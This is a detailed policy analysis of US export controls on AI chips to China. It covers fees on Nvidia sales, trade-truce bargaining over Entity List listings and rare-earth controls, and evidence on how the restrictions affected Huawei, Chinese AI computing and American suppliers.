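ECRA forbids the government to collect a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application (50 U.S.C. 4815(c)). The Constitution also bars any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". The Supreme Court allows charges that pay for a service to exporters, but in 1998 it struck down a harbor charge on exports because the amount depended on the value of the cargo rather than the exporter's use of the harbor.

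The 15 percent payment for the H20 looks most vulnerable under ECRA. It would far exceed the cost of processing an application, and the companies agreed to it in order to get their licenses. The government could argue that the companies volunteered, or that the payment is not connected with the application because it depends on later sales. Neither argument is very convincing if BIS would have refused the licenses without the payment. The constitutional objection is less certain because TSMC makes the H20 in Taiwan, and a chip that goes from there to China without entering the United States is arguably not exported from any state.

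For the H200, the government collects its 25 percent as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. This avoids a direct charge for the license and gives the government a published legal basis, a law that lets the President adjust imports for national security. But the chips are now exported from a state, so the constitutional ban on export taxes could apply if a court treated the tariff as a tax on exports. The tariff also exempts chips for American data centers, which suggests that its main purpose is to collect money from exports. The government's best answer is that the Constitution allows taxes on imports and does not require the government to refund them when the goods leave again.

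A court may never decide either question. Nvidia and AMD would be the obvious plaintiffs, but they want the licenses. Others who oppose the payments would have trouble showing that they were personally harmed.

The payments are also a poor way to deal with a security risk, because they do not make a dangerous sale safer and they give the government a financial reason to approve more sales. A 25 percent tariff on the full price of $2.4 billion of chips would bring in $600 million, more than twice BIS's annual budget.

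### Whether to sell

Supporters of the sales argue that selling to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American products. Most AI developers use Nvidia's software, and a company that switches to Huawei's chips has to rewrite some of its programs. If enough Chinese companies switch, Huawei gains revenue and experience, and may later compete with Nvidia in other countries. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Supporters also argue that revenue from China pays for American research.

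Critics reply that China's main problem is a shortage of good AI chips, which the sales help to ease. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said at a hearing that if Nvidia could sell its chips freely to China, the Communist Party would probably overtake the United States in AI, Nextgov reports. Expert witnesses at the hearing doubted that China was about to take the lead, but warned that the chips could greatly strengthen its AI and military.

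Prices in China support the critics' claim of a shortage. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October 2026, sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers would not pay so much if Chinese chips did the same work.

The argument that sales will keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips holds only if Beijing allows that dependence, and Beijing has been trying to prevent it. Chinese officials reportedly planned to allow purchases of fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training models, and wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for running models. If Beijing keeps to this plan, China will get American chips for the work where its own are weakest, while Huawei keeps much of the rest of the market.

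Nvidia may also be able to keep Chinese customers without selling them H200s. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules. The orders are worth over $35 billion at list price. Some may not lead to deliveries, but they suggest that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's hardware and software even when they can't get its better chips.

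The argument that sales to China fund Nvidia's research depends on whether Nvidia has other buyers. If American customers would buy every chip it can produce, sales to China add little to its research budget. Those sales matter more for older products like the H200, which American customers may no longer want in large numbers.

The dispute divides Republicans. Roll Call (2026) reports that in January 2026 Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 for his bill to make Commerce require licenses for certain AI chips. BIS already required these licenses, but the bill would write the requirement into law, so that a President could not drop it without Congress. Fifteen other Republicans had cosponsored the bill, but David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, endorsed a post saying that it would leave the President fewer options against China.

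## Restrictions as bargaining terms between Washington and Beijing

Because the President can loosen export controls without Congress, he can offer to loosen them in a negotiation. President Trump did so in 2018 for ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. In his second term, the United States and China have bargained over restrictions much more often, and China has built up its own export controls to bargain with.

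### ZTE

In March 2017 ZTE agreed to plead guilty to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran and accepted penalties of up to $1.19 billion. BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order but suspended it on condition that ZTE comply with the settlement. A denial order bars a company from taking part in any trade in goods subject to US export rules. It is usually stricter than an Entity List entry, because exporters have almost no chance of getting a license to supply the company.

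BIS activated the order in April 2018 after finding that ZTE had lied about punishing the employees involved and had paid them full bonuses. ZTE depended on American chips, and within a month it announced that it had stopped its main operations.

On May 13 Trump wrote on Twitter that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", because China had lost too many jobs. The next day he connected the case to the trade deal he was negotiating. In June ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept compliance monitors chosen by BIS for ten years. BIS lifted the ban in July.

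ZTE paid heavily for this, but it is hard to identify what the United States got from China. Around the same time, Chinese regulators reportedly resumed their review of a bid by the American chipmaker Qualcomm for NXP, a Dutch company. They never approved the bid, and Qualcomm gave up in July. The Senate voted 85 to 10 for a defense bill that would have restored the ban on ZTE, but negotiators dropped that provision from the final version. The same law contained ECRA, which gave BIS its present powers.

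### Chip-design software for magnets

On April 4, 2025, two days after Trump announced broad new tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths. These metals are used in the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The two governments agreed in Geneva in May to lower tariffs, but American officials complained that China was still approving too few magnet exports.

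Later that month, BIS sent its letters to the makers of chip-design software. It also began requiring licenses for exports to China of ethane, a raw material for plastics, citing an "unacceptable risk" of military use. Ethane has little obvious connection to Chinese weapons, which suggests that BIS chose at least some of these goods because China needed them.

Before talks in London in June, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the United States expected to ease some export controls in return for rare earths, but not those on Nvidia's most advanced chips. In early July, BIS withdrew the requirements for ethane and design software. The software requirements had been in force for less than six weeks.

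The same bargaining covered a less advanced Nvidia chip, the H20. When the administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the resumption was part of the deal on magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restriction a "negotiating chip", although in April the government had justified it on security grounds.

### The October controls and the Busan truce

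On October 9, 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, China announced export controls that resembled the American ones in several ways. The new controls added five rare earths to the seven China already restricted, and also covered processing equipment and some battery and graphite materials. China also claimed authority over goods made abroad, as the United States does under its foreign direct product rule.

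Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, explains that certain foreign products would have needed a Chinese license if controlled Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of their value. A German motor worth $1,000 could have needed one because it contained $1 worth of these rare earths. The comparable American limit for China is normally 25 percent. China's new rules also had their own ownership test, under which China would normally have refused licenses to companies at least half owned by firms on its lists.

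Trump threatened to raise tariffs by another 100 percent and to control exports of "any and all critical software". He then met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. The United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year and lowered a tariff tied to the fentanyl trade from 20 to 10 percent. China suspended its October controls for a year. It also suspended a December 2024 measure that had nearly banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons makers use. Exporters still needed licenses to ship these materials.

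China also bargained with restrictions on named companies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg count 31 American entities that came off China's export control lists, which stop Chinese companies from selling them dual-use goods, and 21 that came off its "unreliable entity list", which can bar a company from trading with China or investing there. But Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) confirms that China had only paused the restrictions on 16 of these companies.

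China never suspended its April 2025 license requirement for the first seven rare earths. The White House said after Busan that China would issue general licenses amounting to the "de facto removal" of its controls. Almost a year later, American officials were complaining that rare-earth deliveries still fell short, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

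### Listings approved but not published

The United States also stopped adding Chinese companies to the Entity List, although the published truce terms did not mention this. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that officials had told BIS to avoid tough measures against China during the trade talks. BIS kept adding names until October 2025, then added none for more than a year. Koren and Spicher write that Commerce paused export control actions affecting China after the Busan meeting.

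In June 2026, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* cited two people who said the committee that decides on listings had still approved more than 100 companies for listing in 2025, but Commerce had not published the entries. They included the AI developer DeepSeek and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading maker of memory chips. One source said at least 75 of the Chinese entities worked on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models.

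A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to get advanced American chips illegally through shell companies in Southeast Asia. In 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of illicitly extracting capabilities from its Claude models to improve their own. OpenAI told lawmakers that DeepSeek was also targeting OpenAI's models. The accusations about the military and the shell companies are more relevant to export controls, but the government has not published its evidence for them. Reuters could not reach DeepSeek or CXMT for comment.

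A listing would probably matter more to CXMT than to DeepSeek. While unlisted, CXMT could still buy some American chipmaking equipment, whereas DeepSeek already needed a license for advanced chips because it is based in China. A listing would mainly affect DeepSeek's access to ordinary servers and software, and its chances of getting H200s under case-by-case review.

The delay also held up listings that had little to do with AI. Some of the companies had allegedly supplied parts for Russian drones that came down in Poland in September 2025. Officials had also identified dozens of others as risks for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. One of Reuters' sources thought these obscure companies were more important to list, since American suppliers may not know what they do. That seems right, because any exporter's compliance staff will have heard of DeepSeek, but a small trading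 company in Shenzhen may not raise suspicion until BIS names it.

Reuters' sources said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer questions about the unpublished listings or the two companies, but said it used "many policy and enforcement tools", including the Entity List, every day.

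China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, responded that the United States should stop using the Entity List to suppress Chinese companies. But an expert quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the delay "a positive signal" for relations if the report was true. The Communist Party owns the newspaper, so the comment's publication suggests that Beijing valued the freeze, even if it would not publicly credit Washington for it.

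### The Pentagon's list

While Commerce was holding back its listings, the Defense Department was adding names to its own list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, which Congress requires it to publish. Since June 30, 2026, the department has not been allowed to sign contracts with listed companies, and from June 30, 2027, it must also stop buying their products through other suppliers. The list does not stop anyone from selling to the companies or investing in them, though it can hurt their reputation with banks and customers.

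The Pentagon put CXMT on this list under the Biden administration. In the weeks before June 22, 2026, it added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to *China Strikes Back at U.S. Sanctions With New Export Ban* (2026).

China replied on June 22 by banning exports of dual-use goods to 10 American companies. Its commerce ministry said it was responding to the Pentagon's additions, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). The ban also forbids people in other countries to pass Chinese dual-use goods on to the 10 companies. Exporters can ask for approval in cases of special need, according to Tao and Qi's *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (2026), which also reports that the finance ministry barred 46 American companies from Chinese government procurement the same day.

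The procurement ban roughly matched what the Pentagon had done, but the export ban went further. Most of the 10 companies make drones, military vehicles or other defense equipment. China also included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two companies trying to build an American supply chain for magnets. The Pentagon had agreed in 2025 to become MP Materials' largest shareholder. If either company needs Chinese equipment or materials, the ban could prolong the US dependence on China that gives Beijing bargaining power.

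China followed a similar pattern in August. After measures by US telecommunications and homeland security officials, it tightened controls on drone part exports to the United States and penalized several named American organizations. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as threatening "further countermeasures" if the United States added restrictions.

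### Two more months, and a new chip rule

After meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent announced on September 23, 2026, that the two countries would extend the truce from November 10 to January 10, 2027. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) quotes him as saying they were exploring "a bigger deal". Bessent said China was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tons of soybeans but falling behind on other farm goods.

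Both governments put the extension into effect on November 9. China's commerce ministry described its suspensions as part of carrying out the trade consensus, as reported in Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). BIS gave no reason in its notice extending the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, and did not mention China or the talks.

On November 24 China also extended its pause on the metals measure, but kept in force another part of the same 2024 notice, a ban on dual-use exports to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The main measures now stand as follows:

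| Measure | What it restricts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | Companies at least half owned by listed companies | Suspended through January 10, 2027 |
| China's controls of October 2025 | Five rare earths, some battery and graphite materials, and certain foreign-made goods | Suspended through January 10, 2027 |
| China's bans of April 2025 on named companies | 16 American companies on one list and 11 on another | Suspended for two months from November 10, 2026 |
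| China's near-ban of December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | Suspended through January 27, 2027 |
| China's ban of December 2024 | Dual-use goods for American military users | In force |
| China's license requirement of April 2025 | Seven rare earths | In force |

A week after the extensions, the United States tightened its chip controls with a rule on remote access. BIS released it on November 16, as Trump was leaving for Shenzhen, and it took effect on November 19, the day he met Xi there. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or restricts Chinese technology before such meetings. But the timing also fits the uproar over Nvidia and Megaspeed, which had put Lutnick under intense pressure to act. That explanation seems stronger, because there is no sign that Trump offered to withdraw the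 rule in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the trade talks, presumably judged that the truce would survive the rule, which his department helped write.

China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that two days later the presidents agreed to keep the truce and discussed cutting tariffs on about $60 billion of trade. They reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

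BIS ended its freeze on new listings on November 23 by listing the Megaspeed group. Bot Mutiny places the companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, so BIS had still not listed any company in China itself. China extended its pause on the metals measure the next day. By early December it had apparently not taken the countermeasures it had threatened against the chip rule.

### Are names easier to trade than technologies?

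The United States is likely to give up restrictions on named companies before restrictions on technologies, because Beijing can see exactly who benefits and Washington can make the concession without changing what the rest of China may buy. ZTE, the Affiliates Rule and the unpublished listings all fit this expectation. So does Hassett's remark in June 2025, when he ruled out trading away the controls on the most advanced chips.

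The design-software letters and the H20 restriction are evidence of the opposite. Both restricted products for customers across China, and the administration gave up both within about three months. It went further in December 2025, when Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200. That decision is a weaker example of a trade, because Beijing limited imports of the chip and may not have considered the permission much of a concession.

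Removing companies from the Entity List through negotiation has also proved hard. After meeting Xi in Osaka in June 2019, Trump said American companies could sell more equipment to Huawei, but Huawei stayed on the list and BIS tightened the restrictions a year later. SMIC has been on the list since 2020, and the Busan truce removed neither company.

The process for imposing and lifting each restriction explains these cases better than whether the restriction covers a named company or a technology. Removing a company from the Entity List normally takes a unanimous committee vote. Holding back an approved listing takes no vote, and BIS can withdraw an "is informed" letter almost as easily. The ZTE ban was a penalty, not an Entity List entry, so Commerce could settle it directly with the company.

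Older published rules have more often stayed in place, whether they restrict technologies or named companies. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials wanted looser limits on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal, but BIS has kept the control. The Affiliates Rule was also a published regulation, but it was only a month old when Trump agreed to suspend it, and few companies had reorganized their business around it.

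Naming a company may also provoke more retaliation than a technology rule of similar importance. China answered the Pentagon's additions with export bans, even though the Pentagon's list restricts little. Three weeks earlier, BIS had confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licenses for advanced chips, a requirement that affected far more valuable trade. China's commerce ministry only protested, as Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026) shows. Two cases can't settle this, particularly since BIS described its announcement as an old requirement that still applied. China also nearly banned exports of gallium and germanium the day after the December 2024 package, which combined 140 listings with new technology controls.

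### Weakened controls or wasted leverage

Critics say the bargaining lets dangerous buyers keep buying US technology. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the freeze showed that "trade policy is overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". Philip Luck of CSIS compared the Entity List to whack-a-mole, in which a player who stops quickly falls behind.

Bargaining can also make the remaining controls harder to defend. American officials ask the Dutch government to let ASML lose sales in China for security reasons. That request is less convincing if Washington may later lift the same kind of restriction in exchange for soybean purchases. China also has a reason to threaten new mineral controls whenever it wants relief, since its October controls helped get the Affiliates Rule suspended within weeks.

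The case for bargaining is that the United States has a security interest in Chinese minerals as well as in its own restrictions. American missile makers and chip factories need those minerals and cannot replace them quickly. If Washington had kept every restriction and China had cut off magnets, the American military might have lost more than it gained from denying China some software. A truce also gives companies time to open mines and refineries outside China. And a restriction that Washington imposed mainly as leverage is wasted if Washington is never willing to lift it in exchange for something.

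This argument works well for the software letters. BIS gave up a restriction it had created weeks earlier, and China agreed to resume licensing magnets, an important good. The United States was then roughly where it had been before the letters, but with a better supply of magnets.

Bargaining works much less well for the frozen listings. Officials from several departments had examined these companies and approved them for listing because of specific risks, not to create something to trade. The United States held the listings back and suspended the Affiliates Rule. In return, it got a pause in China's newest controls, which Beijing can end at any time, and rare-earth deliveries that American officials considered too small. Commerce could have reduced the damage by delaying only the listings of prominent companies like DeepSeek and publishing those of obscure suppliers, which would probably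 have mattered less to Beijing.

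## What the restrictions have done to Chinese firms and American suppliers

How much Washington gave up by holding back listings depends on what listings and chip rules achieve, and each official aim needs its own test. One aim is to slow the Chinese military's use of advanced chips. The controls meet it if weapons laboratories get fewer or weaker chips than they otherwise would, and their weapons arrive later or work less well. Another is to keep the United States ahead, which requires a wider gap in computing power and AI models than would exist without the controls. Under ECRA, the government is also supposed to keep American firms competitive. A control that left American chipmakers without the money to develop their next products could therefore fail even if it hurt Chinese chipmakers.

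These are all comparisons with what would have happened without the restrictions, which nobody can observe. Huawei lost American suppliers in 2019 and TSMC in 2020, then faced the chip and memory rules of 2022 to 2024, and received Chinese government support throughout. A Chinese developer that releases a better model than expected may have rented chips abroad, bought them before a rule took effect, or found a better algorithm.

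Economists can isolate the effects of listing companies more easily than those of the country-wide chip rules, because BIS lists companies at different times and leaves similar ones unlisted for comparison. The country-wide rules reached every buyer in China at once, so no comparable group of Chinese companies escaped them.

### Listed and unlisted Chinese companies

*Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, revised in February 2025, compared companies that BIS had named with companies it had not named, or had not yet named. Crosignani, Han and colleagues looked up 732 Chinese companies and institutions from the Entity List, the Military End-User List and the Unverified List in a database of suppliers and customers. They tracked companies from three years before BIS named them to three years after.

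The named companies ended more relationships with American suppliers and started more with Chinese ones. Their total number of suppliers did not change significantly, so Chinese suppliers roughly replaced the American ones they lost. Crosignani and colleagues also examined 6,372 suppliers around the world that sold to Chinese firms, 600 of which sold to the named companies. The revenue of non-American suppliers rose after BIS named their customers, and it rose more for those in countries allied with the United States.

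Supplier counts are a poor measure of quality because a Chinese toolmaker may replace an American one in the database but deliver a worse machine. The database also relies on public filings, company websites and news reports, and a company named in the export controls has good reason not to announce who still supplies it.

Other research suggests that Chinese firms responded by inventing more. Crosignani and colleagues cite Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), who found that US export controls encouraged Chinese innovation that relied less on American technology. CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* describes a finding that controls on dual-use technology from 2007 to 2019 led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce "more high-quality innovations". That period ended before BIS controlled AI chips. A firm's inventions can also improve greatly while its products remain far behind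 Nvidia's.

Company accounts show that a listing may have little effect on sales. SMIC's revenue roughly doubled from $3.9 billion in 2020, the year BIS listed it, to $8.0 billion in 2024. Revenue at Hua Hong, a smaller Chinese chipmaker that BIS had not listed by then, also roughly doubled, from $0.96 billion to $2.0 billion. Two companies are too few to prove this, but the result is consistent with the lenient terms of SMIC's listing, which let American suppliers get licenses for most older equipment.

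A listing can do more damage to a chip designer, which may lose the foreign factory that makes its products. But Moore Threads raised about 8 billion yuan ($1.1 billion) on the Shanghai stock exchange in December 2025, two years after BIS added it to the Entity List, and its share price rose more than fivefold on the first day. Investors were presumably betting that Chinese buyers would have to turn to local designers if they could not get Nvidia's best chips. The technology controls may thus have helped a company that the Entity List was meant to hold back.

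### Huawei since 2019

Huawei's annual reports allow a rough separation between the effects of its listing and those of the later rule on foreign-made chips.

| Year | Revenue (billions of yuan) | Research spending (billions of yuan) | Research as share of revenue | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | 102 | 14% | |
| 2019 | 859 | 132 | 15% | BIS lists Huawei in May |
| 2020 | 891 | 142 | 16% | TSMC stops supplying it in September; Huawei sells Honor in November |
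| 2021 | 637 | 143 | 22% | |
| 2022 | 642 | 161 | 25% | |
| 2023 | 704 | 165 | 23% | Huawei returns to 5G phones with a chip from SMIC |
| 2024 | 862 | 180 | 21% | |

Huawei's revenue kept growing for more than a year after the listing, partly because BIS licensed many sales to the company. It fell by 29 percent in 2021, the first full year without chips from TSMC. The sale of Honor explains some of the fall, but the restrictions led to that sale. Losing TSMC therefore seems to have hurt Huawei much more than losing unrestricted access to American goods. By 2024 the company had recovered most of its revenue, and it had increased its research spending every year.

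Huawei announced its Ascend 910 AI chip in October 2018, seven months before the listing, and TSMC made it. After 2020, Huawei had to use SMIC's less advanced process and the components that TSMC made for Sophgo to produce its AI chips.

The research group Epoch AI sees an effect of the restrictions in the design of Huawei's chip for this year, the Ascend 950. The previous chip, the 910C, had two pieces of processing silicon of about 665 square millimeters each. Huawei cut each piece to about 400 square millimeters for the 950, probably because larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect and SMIC's process produces more defects than TSMC's.

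Huawei's newest chip, the 950, performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000. That is about half the TPP of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The H200s that BIS has been licensing for China also have about twice the 950's TPP.

Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. It plans to link 8,192 of them in one system this year, while Nvidia's current racks link 72. Epoch AI considers this Huawei's strongest area. It notes, however, that any two chips in an Nvidia rack can communicate at full speed, while data in Huawei's larger systems passes through shared connections that can become congested. Huawei also compares better with Nvidia on cost when the work depends on memory speed. If a 950DT, the version with faster memory, costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000, both provide the same memory bandwidth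 per dollar.

### China's share of AI computing

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing are uncertain because many owners keep their data centers secret. Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that China had 15 percent of known capacity and the United States 75 percent as of March 2025. They estimated that their data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, so the true shares could be quite different.

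Figures for new production are more recent. Epoch AI converts each company's output into H100-equivalents by dividing the combined TPP of its chips by the TPP of one H100.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents in 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei will produce a little under 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the difference at about 25 times. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range, Huawei reaches only 6 percent. These figures leave out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, and don't measure the computing power of Nvidia chips in China or of those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

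Licensed sales of H200s could be large relative to Huawei's output. BIS approved about 879,000 chips for China in six months. If they were all H200s and all reached Chinese data centers, they would add as much computing power as Huawei will produce this year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that 3 million H200s, fewer than companies applied to sell, would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

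Satellite images provide a partial check on these numbers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units on its buildings, because the heat a building can shed limits the power its computers can use. Four buildings had dense enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, and three appeared to be running. In one image, for example, colored "ghosts" of the cooling fans suggested that they were turning.

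Cottier and Bye estimated from Huawei's sales that the working buildings at Horinger held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, assuming four months between sale and installation. Together these chips have the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much.

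China has the land and electricity for a larger site, so the shortage of chips is the most likely reason that Horinger is so far behind. Colossus 2 is an extreme case, and a country can have plenty of computing power in many smaller data centers. But the largest models are easiest to train on chips in one place, so the size of the biggest site matters too.

### The memory bottleneck

High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output more than anything else at present. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign stacks of it before the controls of December 2024 took effect, according to Epoch AI, which expects them to use up the last of this stockpile in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production this year shows how the company is coping:

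| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type that Chinese factories can make |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

A third of the chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei can no longer legally buy, and half use a slower substitute. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's request, because that stage depends less on memory speed than writing the answer does.

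Of all the restrictions, the memory control has had the clearest effect on Chinese AI chips. Chinese companies had been buying memory in bulk before the United States cut off the supply, and Chinese factories could not replace it in time. The control took more than a year to have its full effect because the companies had stockpiled memory, so a judgment in 2025 would have been too early.

The effect may also fade. The memory maker CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects that to rise to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Based on those figures, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory will shrink from 73 times to 11 times, counting only Chinese-made memory for Huawei.

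Huawei would still fall far short of Nvidia, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a square millimeter as TSMC, because it cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, it would produce about 1 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2028. In an optimistic case for 2030, China would make 18 times as much high-bandwidth memory as at the end of 2026, but Huawei would produce less than a fifth of the computing power that Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

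These forecasts assume that the controls stay and that Chinese companies make no unexpected breakthrough. The freeze on listings may also weaken the memory control just as the stockpile runs out, because CXMT is still unlisted and so can buy some American equipment.

### Why Chinese models are close behind

Chinese AI models lag by much less than the shortage of chips would suggest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the best proprietary models on December 3, 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of about 4.4 months for open-weight models (those anyone can download), many of which are Chinese. The gap may be growing, and Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months. All these estimates compare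 models on public tests, so they leave out any stronger models that American companies keep for themselves.

Better algorithms are part of the explanation. On December 4 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American developer Anthropic, published data on the training of its models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms and also reports large gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training.

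The Horinger data center could do that much work fairly quickly. Its chips have the combined speed of 81,000 H100s, each performing 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If they ran at 30 percent of their peak speed, which is an assumption, the training would take about seven weeks:

81,000 × 989 trillion × 30% ≈ 2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup>) ≈ 4.2 million seconds, or 48 days

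A Chinese developer would still need Anthropic's algorithms to get the same result, and finding good algorithms takes many experiments, which also use chips. The final training run is only a small part of what a leading company needs. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Algorithms also help those who are behind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that a developer can match last year's result with a sixth of the computing power. At that rate, a lag of 93 days corresponds to having only about 1.6 times less computing power:

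6<sup>93/365</sup> ≈ 1.6

A developer with 1/25 as much computing power would be almost two years behind. Leading Chinese companies are not that far behind, so they must have more computing power than Huawei's output suggests, better access to ideas, or both. They had older Nvidia chips and rented newer ones abroad. American companies also spread their much larger supply over many projects and customers.

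Chinese developers can also train a model on the answers of a stronger American one, a method called distillation. This requires few restricted chips because the American company provides the computing power to build and run the stronger model.

Huawei's chips have been more useful for running AI models than for training them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Running a finished model is easier, and in December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses a bolder claim by Meituan, a Chinese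 delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. If that is true, the software problems that stopped DeepSeek no longer rule out training a large model on Chinese chips.

The controls therefore probably limit the amount of AI China can run more than the quality of its best model. Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeds its supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). For now, Huawei has few chips to spare for other markets, which weakens the argument that the United States must sell Nvidia chips to China to keep Huawei out of those markets.

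### What the restrictions cost American suppliers

The New York Fed study gives the best estimate of what listings cost American companies. It compared suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had named with exporters to China of similar size, in the same industry, whose customers it had not named. Within 20 trading days of the announcement, the share prices of 156 affected suppliers fell by an average of 2.5 percent relative to what the market's movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the group lost about $130 billion in total.

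Over the next three years the affected suppliers' revenue was 8.6 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and they employed 6.6 percent fewer people. Their operating profit fell by a quarter of its average. Banks lent them less and charged them more. They did not significantly cut their investment in buildings and equipment.

The suppliers also ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not named, and started at least 60 percent fewer with new Chinese customers. The increase in ended relationships was from a low base, since an affected supplier ended only about one every two years on average. Crosignani and colleagues think suppliers feared that other Chinese firms would pass goods on to the listed ones, or that BIS would list them next. The suppliers did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for the loss.

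The $130 billion is a loss in the companies' market value, not lost revenue or an annual cost. The share-price data end in 2022, so the estimate mainly covers restrictions on named companies and captures little of the chip rules' effect.

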